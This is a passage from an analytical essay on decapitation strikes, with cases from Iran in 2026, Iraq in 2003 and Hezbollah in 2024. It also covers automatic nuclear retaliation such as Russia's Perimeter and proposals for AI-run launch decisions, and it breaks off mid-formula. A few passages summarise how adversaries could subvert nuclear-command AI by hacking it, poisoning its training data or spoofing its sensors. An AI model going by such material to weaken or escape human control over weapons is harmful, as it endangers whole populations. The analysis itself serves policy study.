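Iran had responded more slowly in June 2025, when Israel killed several of its top commanders at the start of a 12-day war. Iran sent drones but fired no missiles for 18 hours, according to Cicurel. Khamenei was alive then and could order retaliation himself. In 2026 he was dead or dying, yet the missiles came much sooner, which suggests that preparation mattered more than his survival.

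Iran's advance warning may explain some of the difference. The attack followed months of the largest American military build-up in the region since the Iraq War (Rajan 2026, *Killing the Leader, Not the Regime*), so Iranian missile crews had good reason to be ready.

### Orders given before the war

Reuters reported on 4 March that the Guards had expected an attack on their leaders and had passed authority far down the ranks. A deputy defence minister, Reza Talaeinik, said on television that each commander had named successors spanning three ranks. If one died, the next was supposed to take over immediately.

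Iran calls the decentralised command of its Revolutionary Guards "mosaic defence". The National's *Iran's 'mosaic defence'* (2026) traces it to the mid-2000s. Mohammad Ali Jafari, who led the Guards from 2007 to 2019, divided their command into 31 cells that could each keep fighting if the others were gone. Tehran has one cell and 30 provinces have one each, according to Business Today's *31 autonomous war units* (2026), and local commanders can launch missiles or drones without orders from above.

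Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that units were acting on general instructions they had received in advance. This sounds like pre-delegation, but he had reasons to say it whether or not it was entirely true. He was telling the United States and Israel that killing more leaders would be pointless, and he was distancing the government from attacks on Gulf countries that had lobbied for peace talks. Iran has not published the instructions, so outsiders don't know how much freedom provincial commanders had.

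Some central control survived. A security official told Reuters that Pakpour's replacement, Ahmad Vahidi, attended every high-level meeting. Alex Plitsas, a former American counterterrorism official, reasoned in the Atlantic Council's *Iran’s supreme leader is dead. Here’s what it means* that either a designated successor or senior officers must have directed the first day's attacks, which he thought looked carefully measured. The president, the speaker of parliament and Khamenei's chief adviser, Ali Larijani, were also still alive. Iran is therefore an example of a state losing many of its leaders at once, but not all of them.

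### Why the missile fire fell

Iran's missile fire dropped quickly after the first day. On 4 March General Dan Caine, the top American military officer, said missile launches were down 86 per cent and drone launches 73 per cent (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Cicurel's daily counts show a similar fall.

| Day of the war | Ballistic missiles fired at all targets |
|---|---|
| 1 | 428 |
| 2 | 170 |
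| 3 | 186 |
| 4 | 108 |
| 5 | 42 |

American and Israeli officials said the fall in Iranian missile fire showed that they were destroying Iran's launchers and missile stocks. The Institute for the Study of War cited a senior Israeli military official's claim that Israel had put 260 to 290 of an estimated 410 to 440 launchers out of action. CSIS thinks a breakdown in command after the strikes on leaders may have contributed, especially at first, and that Iran may also have been saving its missiles.

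The pattern fits the loss of launchers better than paralysis of command. Iran fired most on the first day. If the deaths of commanders had been the main cause, it should have fired least that day, when confusion was greatest, and more as successors took over. Some damage to command is still possible, since crews could have carried out prepared orders at first and then struggled to get new ones. Israeli intelligence claimed that missile troops were deserting and refusing orders, but Israel had an interest in saying so.

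Kasra Aarabi, who studies the Revolutionary Guards for an American group opposed to the Iranian government, said that what he called increasingly wild attacks on civilian targets in the Gulf might be a sign of weakening command. Reuters cautioned that they may have been deliberate, to show that attacking Iran would hurt everyone.

Iran's launches fell but did not stop. Cicurel predicted on 6 March that within days or a week Iran might be unable to fire missiles at Israel. But a count that TRT World published around the end of March put the total at 6,770 missiles and drones, including 600 missiles fired at Israel. Cicurel had counted 187 against Israel in the first five days, so roughly 400 came later.

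### Who took over and how the war went on

Iran's constitution provides for a three-man council to govern until an assembly of clerics chooses a new supreme leader. The council took over on 1 March, and a week later the assembly chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba. Senior Iranians said the Revolutionary Guards forced the choice through over the doubts of more pragmatic figures, according to *Iran’s new leader, still silent, was elevated by the Revolutionary Guards* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026).

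Israel kept killing senior officials, including Larijani and the commander of the Basij, the Guards' volunteer street force, on 17 March and the intelligence minister the next day. These deaths did not bring the government down either. *Decapitation Without Collapse*, from the Institute for European Policymaking at Bocconi University, points to Iran's many overlapping centres of power and the succession plans it had been making since the 2025 war. Khamenei was 86, so Iran would have needed a successor soon in any case.

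Iran's new leadership has been harder to bargain with. President Trump had hoped to topple the Islamic Republic, and later claimed that the war had given more influence to officials willing to compromise. But *After 6 months of war, hardliners consolidate power in Iran* (Keath and Rising, 2026) described a leadership of veteran generals and hard-line clerics around a supreme leader whom nobody had seen in public. Reuters' *Iran’s Guards Seize Wartime Power, Blunting Supreme Leader’s Role* (2026) reported that by late April the country no longer had one undisputed figure who could settle arguments, and that this may have hardened its position on talks.

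It is hard to say how much of this came from killing Khamenei, who might have fought on for just as long. Iran's leaders also distrust American offers because the country was attacked twice during negotiations. President Masoud Pezeshkian still argues for a settlement, so the hardliners have not silenced everyone.

The two sides agreed a ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June, but the memorandum soon collapsed over the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). The war still had no settlement on 4 December, more than nine months after Khamenei's death. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that day that Iran was refusing to reopen the strait until the United States met seven conditions, while the American navy blockaded Iranian ports.

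### The failed attempt on Saddam Hussein

The United States opened its invasion of Iraq in March 2003 with a strike on Dora Farms, a compound near Baghdad where the CIA believed Saddam Hussein was staying. He wasn't there. Human Rights Watch later found that none of the 50 acknowledged American strikes on Iraqi leaders during the invasion had killed its intended target.

Saddam survived the American attempts to kill him during the 2003 invasion, so his death cannot explain Iraq's weak response. Iraq fired a few missiles at Kuwait, its air force stayed on the ground, and Baghdad fell in three weeks. American troops had carried protective suits because they expected chemical weapons, but Iraq no longer had a usable stockpile. Saddam feared a coup and had discouraged his generals from coordinating with each other or acting on their own, which probably contributed to the weak response.

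Aarabi says the Guards developed their decentralised system after watching the Iraqi army collapse in 2003. Iraq's commanders had been afraid to act without their leader, even though he was still alive. With their own leader dead in 2026, Iran's commanders already knew roughly what to do.

Saddam had once made a plan more like Iran's. In the 1990s, Iraqi officials told United Nations inspectors that missile units had advance authority during the 1991 Gulf War to use chemical and biological warheads if Baghdad came under nuclear attack. No such attack came, so the plan was never tested.

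### Hezbollah in 2024

Israel's campaign against Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed armed movement in Lebanon, is the best recent example of an attack on leaders followed by a weak response. Hezbollah had perhaps 150,000 rockets and missiles, and Israeli analysts expected it to fire thousands a day in a full-scale war. On 17 and 18 September 2024, thousands of its pagers and hand-held radios exploded. On 20 September Israel killed the commanders of its best troops, and on 27 September it killed Hassan Nasrallah, who had led the movement for 32 years. His likely successor died a few days later.

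Hezbollah kept firing, but on most days it launched no more than about 200 rockets, missiles and drones. It accepted a ceasefire in late November without the truce in Gaza it had demanded.

Nasrallah's death only partly explains Hezbollah's limited missile fire. Within about ten days, Israel had also damaged the group's communications, killed many middle-ranking commanders and bombed large numbers of launchers and weapons stores. Hezbollah may also have held back some missiles because it feared what Israel would do to Lebanon. Its fighters in the south, who needed fewer orders from Beirut, resisted Israeli ground troops for weeks.

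Hezbollah also recovered to some extent, and joined the war on Iran's side in March 2026, about 17 months after Nasrallah's death. A source close to the group told The National that Iran's allies now had no central command room and worked from a shared understanding of the dangers. If this is accurate, Hezbollah had moved towards the same solution as Iran.

### What the research measures

Scholars disagree about whether killing leaders works, partly because they define success differently. The political scientist Robert Pape compared more than 30 air campaigns in *Bombing to Win* (1996). He found that bombing forced governments to give in mainly when it wrecked their military plans. Attacks on leaders rarely succeeded, because leaders are hard to find and their successors often continue the same policies. But few of the campaigns mainly targeted leaders, so he had little evidence on this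 point.

A day after Khamenei's death, Pape returned to the subject in *Killing an enemy leader often escalates conflict and chaos* (2026), using the example of the Chechen separatist leader Dzhokhar Dudayev. Russia traced Dudayev's satellite phone and killed him with two missiles in April 1996. Power then moved to commanders who were less willing to negotiate. Four months later Chechen fighters recaptured their capital, and Russia agreed to withdraw. Pape argues that a successor to a martyred leader has to show resolve. His argument fits Iran fairly well, but one case cannot show how often killing a leader leads to escalation.

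Other researchers have studied militant groups, which provide many more cases. Jenna Jordan's *When Heads Roll* (2009) examined 298 times a group lost a leader between 1945 and 2004, and counted each as a success if the group was inactive for the next two years. She found that groups that lost a leader were no more likely to collapse than groups that didn't. Large, old, religious and separatist groups were especially resilient.

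Jordan's comparison may make killing leaders look less useful than it is. Governments try hardest to kill the leaders of dangerous groups, and dangerous groups would probably last longer anyway. Patrick Johnston tried to solve this problem in *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) by comparing successful attempts on insurgent leaders with failed ones. Whether a bomb kills its target often depends on luck, such as whether he has just left the building, so the two sets of groups should otherwise be similar. Johnston found that governments were more likely to win, and insurgent attacks more likely to decline, after a successful attempt than after a failed one.

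Bryan Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012) measured how long 207 terrorist groups survived between 1970 and 2008. Groups that lost a leader were more likely to end, especially young ones. A group that lost its leader in its first year was more than eight times as likely to end as one that did not. The effect fell by half over the first ten years of a group's life and had more or less disappeared after 20. Price did not require a group to end within two years, so a group that ended eight years after losing its leader could support his conclusion but count as a failure in Jordan's study.

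In *The war in Iran*, O'Neill (2026), a former senior American intelligence officer, points out that even the more favourable studies find that killing leaders helps only under certain conditions. He thinks such killings can disrupt an enemy but rarely make it collapse, and that a state is harder to break than a militant group. A state usually has a constitution, a bureaucracy and several armed services that can continue without any particular person.

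In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared successful and failed assassination attempts on national leaders since 1875. They found that killing an autocrat made a lasting move towards democracy more likely. This suggests that a leader's death can change a state, but such changes take months or years.

An attacker worried about nuclear retaliation needs to know what happens in the first few hours after a strike. None of these studies measures that, or separates organisations that had prepared to retaliate without their leaders from those that had not. Hezbollah was more than 40 years old and survived, as Price and Jordan would predict, but its response in 2024 was still much weaker than Israel had feared. A government's collapse would not rule out retaliation either, because it could still fire its missiles before it fell.

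### When killing leaders weakened the response

Attacks on leaders seem to weaken a response most when the attacker also destroys what the survivors need to act. Israel did this to Hezbollah by hitting its communications, commanders and weapons almost at once. Surprise also helps, as Iran's 18-hour delay in responding in June 2025 suggests. An enemy whose officers are afraid to act without permission, as in Saddam's Iraq, may respond weakly even if its leader is alive.

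Killing Iran's leaders in February 2026 did little to prevent a quick response. Iran was expecting an attack, had named successors and had given its forces instructions. Its crews also still had missiles and launchers, and better preparation would not have helped them much if the attackers had destroyed those first.

In a nuclear war, a delay would help the attacker only if the attacker could use it to destroy the surviving weapons. Eighteen hours would give aircraft time to hunt for missiles on trucks, but a submarine at sea might still be just as hard to find.

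A steep fall in missile fire would also come too late if the missiles were nuclear. By Cicurel's count, Iran fired 46 per cent of the first five days' missiles on the first day. If it fired only 170 that day, the lower figure, and defences stopped 90 per cent of them, the best rate that CSIS reports for some Gulf states, 17 would still have got through. An attacker can tolerate that many conventional missiles, but the same number with nuclear warheads could destroy 17 cities.

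Iran's example may, however, make nuclear retaliation look more certain than it is. Letting local officers fire conventional missiles is much less dangerous than letting them fire nuclear ones. Reuters warned that Iran's system could lead mid-ranking officers into a wider war by mistake, and on 4 March Iran fired on Turkey, a member of NATO. Iran could survive such an error, but a mistaken nuclear launch might get a country destroyed. A nuclear state may therefore give its officers less freedom than Iran gave its missile crews, and so depend more on a launch order that a decapitation strike could prevent.

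## Automatic retaliation systems

If a British submarine commander ever opened the prime minister's letter, Britain would probably be in ruins, and firing the missiles would save nobody there. Threatening to retaliate makes sense because it may prevent an attack, but carrying out the threat after an attack only adds to the dead. An attacker who understands this may doubt that the survivors would fire.

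A government could reduce doubt about whether it would retaliate by building a machine that does so even if no survivor wants to. Such a machine is fail-deadly, because it attacks if it loses contact with its commanders, whereas a fail-safe machine stays inactive when something breaks.

The American strategist Herman Kahn took this idea to its limit in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a "doomsday machine", a computer linked to sensors across the United States and to a device that could kill everyone on Earth. If the sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the country, the computer would set off the device. Kahn opposed building it because, although it would be frightening and almost certain to work, nobody could control it and one mistake would end humanity.

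The economist Thomas Schelling, writing in the same period, stressed that a commitment deters only if the other side knows about it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a Soviet doomsday machine fails as a deterrent because the Soviet Union has switched it on but not yet announced it when a deranged American general orders an attack.

### How Perimeter works

The nearest real equivalent of an automatic retaliation system is Perimeter, a Soviet system often called the "Dead Hand" by Western writers, which entered service in January 1985. In *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026), Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, explains that the name strictly refers to only one of several ways to transmit a launch order. Most people, however, use it for the whole Soviet procedure for retaliating after a decapitation strike.

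The procedure begins when early-warning sensors detect a missile attack. The country's leaders can then issue a "preliminary command", which allows command posts to send a launch order later but does not itself launch any missiles. The posts wait for that order from the central command post. If they lose contact with the leadership and have confirmation of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on the country's territory, they can issue the order themselves.

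Perimeter's command rockets carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. They fly across the country broadcasting the launch order, and missiles in surviving silos take off without any action from their crews. Later versions could also reach mobile missiles, submarines and bombers. In a 1984 test, according to the Russian news site RBC, a rocket launched from near Polotsk, in what is now Belarus, sent an order to a heavy missile in Kazakhstan. The missile took off and hit a test range in Kamchatka, in Russia's far east.

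In the journalist Nicholas Thompson's slightly different account, *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), a high official would switch the system on during a crisis, and it would then monitor seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors for signs of nuclear explosions. If it found them and the link to the General Staff was dead, authority to launch would pass to the officers on duty in a protected bunker. Podvig thinks leaders would normally issue the preliminary command only after detecting an attack. The difference affects the risk of a mistake, because a system switched on in a crisis could stay active for weeks.

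### Whether Perimeter was ever fully automatic

Russian officers distinguish an "automated" system, in which machines do much of the work but a person makes the final decision, from an "automatic" one, which needs no further decision once someone has switched it on. Machines clearly did part of Perimeter's work, since the command rockets could launch the silo missiles without the missile crews. The dispute is over whether the command rockets could launch without an officer's order.

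The best witness is Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked directly on nuclear command and control and later wrote a book about it. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, revealed Perimeter to the public in 1993, but his source was Yarynich, according to *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026). Yarynich later clarified that the final decision belonged to people in a protected command post. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) is careful and detailed, but much of its account of the system also relies on Yarynich, whom Hoffman interviewed. Agreement between the three men is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent accounts would be.

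A Soviet memorandum from 1985 provides more independent evidence. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's department for the defence industry, complained that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation was not getting enough attention. Under the proposal, leaders would have switched on the automatic mode when war seemed imminent and told the adversary, which would have met Schelling's condition. Belyakov is unlikely to have complained if the system already worked this way.

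The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) describes another design that the Soviet Union abandoned. Once Perimeter was activated, its command rockets would have launched automatically unless they received an order to stop within a set time. Planners dropped this design because they might have been unable to stop the launch.

The evidence on the other side is of mixed quality. Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired Russian colonel, wrote that Perimeter assessed the situation and made decisions independently. But *Kavkaz, Perimeter, and 'Dead Hand'*, a summary of his article on the blog Russian Defense Policy, only guesses that he had first-hand experience. Timoshenko also claimed that Russia took the system off duty in 1995, but the commander of Russia's missile forces has since contradicted that claim.

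Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who helped develop Perimeter and led work on a new control component for it after 2005, wrote in a veterans' newspaper that Russia can now retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. Podvig accepts this but thinks the capability already existed in the 1980s. In 2006, however, he had written that Perimeter "did not and does not have" an automatic response. Podvig's two statements are hard to reconcile unless the earlier one was about the command rockets alone and the later one is about the wider command system. Most likely, the equipment could run without a final human decision, but Soviet leaders never chose to use it that way. There is no comparable evidence about what Russia's leaders have chosen since the upgrade.

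Podvig doubts that the distinction between a human and an automatic launch matters very much at the last stage, because an officer who turns a key whenever a red light comes on does little more than a wire from the light to the launcher would. He worries more about automation earlier, when machines assess the warning and leaders have to decide whether to issue the preliminary command. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia’s NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, reports that designers planned to let operators examine satellite images themselves but later removed this channel, because they trusted their algorithm more than an operator under stress. The system raises the threat level automatically, and an operator who thinks it is wrong can only argue for blocking the report.

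### Perimeter today

Perimeter is still in service. General Sergei Karakayev, who commands Russia's missile forces, confirmed in 2011 that it was on combat duty. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, said it had even improved, but admitted that it could launch only the missiles that survived the enemy's first strike.

In September 2026 three news organisations reported that Russia had greatly enlarged a command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) shows from procurement files that between 2018 and 2024 the military bought more than 600 kilometres of electric cable for the site and enough steel for three Eiffel Towers. According to The Insider, a Russian colonel has said that the rebuilt post began combat duty in 2023.

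Podvig rejects the word "reactivated". The investigators found a poster giving the history of the unit that runs the site, and he thinks it leaves no doubt that the post never stopped operating. He also considers a command system that can survive an attack a normal part of a nuclear force, and he sees no sign of paranoia in the upgrade. His reading fits Karakayev's and Yesin's statements better than a sudden revival does.

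The Soviet Union told nobody about Perimeter, so in its early years the system probably did little to deter the United States. Jeffrey Lewis, an American nuclear expert, recalled that some people in American intelligence did not want to believe in it, according to the Ukrainian news site Glavcom. Russia's state media now advertise it. In September 2026 the military commentator Mikhail Khodaryonok told Vesti, a state news service, that no enemy would escape retaliation by paralysing Russia's leadership.

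iDNES.cz's *Objekt 1335. Rusové obnovili bunkr soudného dne* reports that experts think Russia published the tenders on purpose, so that the West would learn of the work. This seems doubtful, because Danwatch found that Russian officials repeatedly tried to restrict access to the database.

An American or Chinese planner who hoped to prevent Russian retaliation by destroying Moscow would therefore take an enormous risk. Perimeter would do much less to deter a conventional raid on a data centre, because no nuclear explosion would confirm an attack. But an attacker that tried to disable Perimeter first might provoke a nuclear response. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in Podvig's book on Russia's arsenal, explains that Russian doctrine allows for a first strike in reply to an attack on key parts of the warning or command systems.

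### North Korea's law

North Korea has publicly committed itself to automatic retaliation. In September 2022 its parliament passed a law that gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the country's nuclear weapons. If an attack endangers the command system, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", following a plan made in advance. It also permits nuclear use if an attack on the leadership, nuclear or not, has begun or seems near.

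South Korea has openly planned to strike the North's leaders in a war, so the law is probably a reply to that plan. The law covers conventional attacks, unlike Perimeter's reported conditions. It is unclear whether "automatically" refers to a machine or to officers with standing orders. Officers seem more likely, since North Korea has few of the sensors a machine would need.

A leader with a small territory and a small arsenal has good reason to threaten automatic retaliation, but the trigger is dangerously vague. In a crisis, a North Korean commander who lost contact with Pyongyang because of a power cut or a cyberattack might conclude that a decapitation strike had begun. South Korean and American forces would then have little time to convince him otherwise.

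### The proposal for an American dead hand

The United States once had command rockets too. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* describes them as very similar to Perimeter's. They broadcast only orders that people had given, and the Air Force retired them in 1991.

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, published by the website War on the Rocks in August 2019, the nuclear deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening the time a president would have to detect an attack, choose a response and order it. They suggested that the United States might therefore need an AI system to do all three, using responses that people had decided beforehand.

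Despite its title, Lowther and McGiffin's proposal is quite different from Perimeter. The Soviet system waits for nuclear explosions, whereas they wanted a system fast enough to respond while the attack was still under way. Under their proposal, a false warning could start a war even if nothing had exploded.

Critics replied that a president does not have to decide before the warheads land, because American submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate later. No two nuclear-armed sides have ever fought a nuclear war, so developers would also have to train the AI on invented examples. The following month Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's centre for AI, rejected the idea. He said nobody was keener than he was to bring AI into the armed forces, but he made an exception for nuclear command and control.

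The submarine argument is a strong answer to the concern that a president would run out of time, but a weaker answer to the risk of a decapitation strike, since submarine crews still need a valid order. The United States could deal with that problem without letting software decide whether an attack is real, by giving more people authority in advance to order retaliation, as Eisenhower did.

### Wu's argument that decapitation no longer matters

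Shaoyuan Wu, of the research company EPINOVA, makes a broader case for this kind of commitment in *When Decapitation No Longer Matters* (2026). He argues that striking first is rational only if it lowers the probability, scale or certainty of retaliation. In his view, destroying bases, power stations or communications helps only by disrupting the people who would order retaliation, so any such strike must include decapitation. If a state authorised retaliation in advance and had AI systems carry it out without further approval, killing its leaders would gain the attacker nothing. Wu calls this condition "decapitation irrelevance" and argues that it would remove the reason to strike first.

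Wu wants people, not AI, to decide whether to go to war. People would set the conditions for retaliation beforehand, and machines would act once those conditions were met. He thinks this would make crises safer, because an enemy could no longer hope to frighten or confuse a leader at the last moment. He applies the argument mainly to pre-emptive strikes but thinks it also weakens the case for preventive ones.

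His claim that decapitation is necessary is wrong. A counterforce strike reduces the scale of retaliation even if every leader survives, because destroyed missiles cannot be launched. The table uses the earlier example of a rival with 400 warheads and an attack that destroys 95 per cent of them. It gives the average number of warheads the attacker should expect in return, assuming that any surviving warheads will certainly be fired if the leaders are alive and that killing the leaders halves the chance.

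| What the attacker destroys | Retaliation needs a leader's order | Retaliation is automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders only | 200 | 400 |
| Weapons only | 20 | 20 |
| Both | 10 | 20 |

In both columns, the attack on the weapons accounts for most of the reduction in retaliation. Decapitation adds an even chance of no retaliation at all, which an incomplete counterforce strike cannot offer. Automatic retaliation removes that chance, which is a real benefit but a much narrower result than Wu's.

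Wu accepts that an attacker who could destroy nearly all the weapons, and be sure of having done so, would defeat any system of retaliation, but replies that an attacker could hardly ever be so sure. That may be true, but the difficulty of counterforce does not show that decapitation is necessary, and Wu's reply would be much weaker if AI made hidden weapons easy to find.

AI is also less important to the argument than Wu suggests. Eisenhower's advance orders and the British letters already allow retaliation without a living leader. Wu acknowledges that Cold War governments used such methods and that his argument does not depend on how much a state automates. Software would add certainty that nobody refuses to retaliate, but an attacker would believe this only if it trusted the software to work after a nuclear attack.

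Automatic retaliation would give an attacker new targets, such as the sensors that confirm an attack and the software that interprets their data. As with advance orders to officers, publishing the details would make the threat more credible but might help an enemy defeat the system, a risk that worried the Soviet government in the 1980s.

Wu expects designers to set strict conditions for retaliation, since they could not easily stop it once it began. Strict conditions reduce the risk of a mistake, but they also show the enemy how far it can go without triggering retaliation. Wu expects rivals to turn to cyber interference and other acts below that threshold, which he regards as a fairly safe outlet for their competition. Automatic nuclear retaliation would therefore give an AI programme almost no protection against sabotage.

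### False alarms

The best-known argument for keeping people involved comes from the night of 26 September 1983. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) recounts that Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow when Soviet satellites reported a handful of incoming American missiles. Petrov had learned to expect hundreds in a real attack, and no radar had confirmed these, so he reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the satellites' error.

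Petrov may not have prevented a nuclear war single-handedly, since Soviet leaders would still have had to decide whether to retaliate, as Roggeveen, of Australia's Lowy Institute, points out. Perimeter was not yet in service, and even if it had been, a satellite warning without explosions would not have met its reported conditions for launch. The incident is therefore much better evidence against a system that acts on warning, such as Lowther and McGiffin's, than against one that waits for explosions.

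Yarynich described a less famous mistake that is more relevant to Perimeter. The missile forces' command centre once sent out a preliminary command in error. Only one missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness, while the others recognised the mistake. Software with the same instructions would presumably have raised readiness in every division.

Even a very reliable system becomes dangerous if it runs for long enough. Suppose an automatic system has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of activating by mistake. The probability that it goes 50 years without a mistake is 0.999 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 0.951. The chance of at least one mistaken launch is therefore

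1 − 0.999^50 = 0.049

or about 5 per cent. If two rivals each had such a system, the figure would be about 10 per cent. With a yearly chance of 1 per cent, a single system would have a 39 per cent chance of a mistaken launch in 50 years.

A human check can greatly reduce the risk of a mistaken launch without being very reliable. If the chance of a false activation is 1 per cent a year and officers stop nine out of ten, the yearly risk falls to 0.1 per cent and the 50-year risk falls from 39 to 5 per cent. Wu objects, correctly, that human judgement has always been an inconsistent safeguard, but it could still prevent most mistaken launches if officers sometimes question the machine's output.

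Switching the system on only in a crisis should also reduce the risk, though by less than the short running time suggests. A system that is active for two weeks every ten years would run for about ten weeks in 50 years. But real military movements, cyberattacks and broken communications are most likely in a crisis. If the risk per day were 100 times higher than in peacetime, the chance of a mistaken launch over 50 years would still be about 2 per cent.

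A government has to weigh these risks against the attacks the system would prevent. If a mistaken launch is as bad as an enemy attack, a system with a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of launching by mistake must lower the yearly chance of an attack by more than 0.1 percentage points to be worth having. If a country's submarines and advance orders had already cut the chance of an attack to 0.05 per cent a year, the system would not be worth having even if it prevented every attack.

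A system that waits for explosions before retaliating, as Perimeter does, could also make an accidental war less likely than launch on warning would. Thompson found that the Soviet Union built Perimeter partly to deter its own leaders from acting rashly. A general secretary who saw an ambiguous warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. Steven Pifer, a former American ambassador to Ukraine, makes a similar point, though Glavcom reports that the apparent increase in automation worries him.

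### Deception and launches that nobody can stop

An enemy might also deceive the system. Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, warn that a rival nuclear power could hide real missiles from warning sensors, while a terrorist group could create false ones to start a war between two countries. Software trained to recognise Russian and Chinese missiles might misread a new North Korean one. Operators might miss the error, because a system that correctly reports "no attack" every day for years seems more reliable than it is.

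Some participants in workshops that RAND held in 2017 thought an adversary would be able to subvert even a very capable AI. They worried that an enemy might hack the system, corrupt its training data or manipulate its inputs (Geist and Lohn, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, 2018).

Requiring a real nuclear explosion before retaliating makes a system harder to deceive, but it could still retaliate by mistake. If leaders had activated Perimeter during a crisis, a terrorist nuclear bomb in Moscow might meet both of its main conditions by causing a nuclear explosion and cutting off the leadership at the same moment. An officer might wonder why there had been only one explosion. A fully automatic system would take this into account only if its designers had anticipated it, and it would still need a way to identify which country, if any, to retaliate against.

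No country is known to be able to recall its own nuclear missiles or destroy them in flight after a mistaken launch. With Perimeter, one command rocket launched by mistake could trigger the launch of many missiles. The country under attack would probably detect them within minutes and retaliate before anyone could explain the mistake.

Falcone and colleagues support an alternative first proposed by James Winnefeld, a retired American admiral. Under this policy, called "decide under attack", the president could respond to a warning by ordering a delayed strike, then cancel it if the warning proved false. The order would remain valid if the president died. The policy resembles the Soviet preliminary command, but would leave more of the decision with an elected leader. Its main weakness is that an enemy might fake an attack convincingly and then cut communications so the president could not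 cancel the strike.

### Promises of human control

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to human control over every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. This covers warnings as well as the final order, since warnings inform the decision.

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the affirmation in their published accounts of the meeting, but it was not a treaty and had no provision for inspection. It covered only the decision to use the weapons, so either country could still use AI in other parts of nuclear command and control, such as analysing warnings or recommending a response.

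After President Trump and Xi held talks in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI, according to VOA. This would go beyond the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But VOA also reported that none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned the agreement. China's account included only the more general line that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

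None of these promises clearly rules out retaliation that leaders authorise in advance. A government could argue that a person made the decision by switching the system on, which is roughly how Wu defines human control. A promise to require a new human decision before each launch would exclude a fully automatic system, but it would still allow one in which an officer approved every launch the system recommended. Other countries would find it very hard to verify compliance, because the difference between automatic launch and launch with human approval could be a few lines of software in a bunker closed to foreigners.

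## Whether advanced AI could disarm a nuclear rival

Advance orders, sealed letters and automatic systems are useful only if a country still has weapons to fire after an attack. Some writers think advanced AI could let an attacker destroy or neutralise all of a rival's weapons.

If advanced AI could disarm a nuclear rival, a government that falls behind in AI could eventually lose its nuclear deterrent and have to accept whatever terms its rival sets. This fear is the strongest motive for attacking a rival's AI programme. If AI could not do this, a government could lose the AI race and still be too dangerous to invade, so it would have much less reason to attack. Its rival's nuclear weapons would also remain secure, which is the strongest reason to leave the rival's data centres alone. A commentary from LawAI, an institute that studies AI and the law, similarly argues that the winner of the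 race will not rule the world if AGI leaves deterrence intact, but that countries will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate if AGI threatens deterrence.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describe three ways to defeat a rival's deterrent. An attacker could destroy the whole arsenal (which strategists call a "splendid first strike"), stop the order to retaliate from getting through, or intercept the missiles. They doubt that AI will make any of these reliable, but are less sure if AI improves very suddenly.

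### How close to perfect an attack would have to be

Suppose a rival has 300 nuclear weapons, each in a different place, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If success against one weapon makes no difference to the others, three survive on average. The probability that none survive is

0.99^300 = 0.049

or about 5 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of leaving no survivors, the attacker would need to destroy each weapon with a probability of about 99.98 per cent, which allows roughly one failure in 5,800 attempts.

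| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | about 1 in 5 million |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.983% | 0.05 | 95% |

In practice, some warheads are kept together. Those on a submarine survive or sink together, so a planner has to count each submarine as a single target. Suppose 240 of the 300 warheads are on separate launchers on land and the other 60 are on three submarines at sea, with 20 on each. If the attacker has an 80 per cent chance of sinking each submarine, it has only a 51 per cent chance of sinking all three. Even if it destroyed everything on land, there would be a 49 per cent chance that at least 20 warheads survived. Winter-Levy says a single submarine could carry as many as 200.

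The attacker's failures may also have a common cause, such as a flaw in the targeting software. In an extreme case, there is a 1 per cent chance that the enemy has fooled the software completely and every weapon survives, and a 99 per cent chance that the attack destroys them all. Each weapon still has a 99 per cent chance of being destroyed, and the average number of survivors is still three. But the chance of total success rises from 5 to 99 per cent, and the attacker has a 1 per cent chance of facing all 300 weapons. Correlation could therefore make an attack look much more tempting, especially to a leader who underestimated the chance of a common flaw.

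*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper on the race to AGI, includes a formula for how confident a nuclear attacker should be. Let V be the value of victory, D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and π the probability that the strike disarms the enemy. Leaving out the cost of the strike itself, attacking is worthwhile only if

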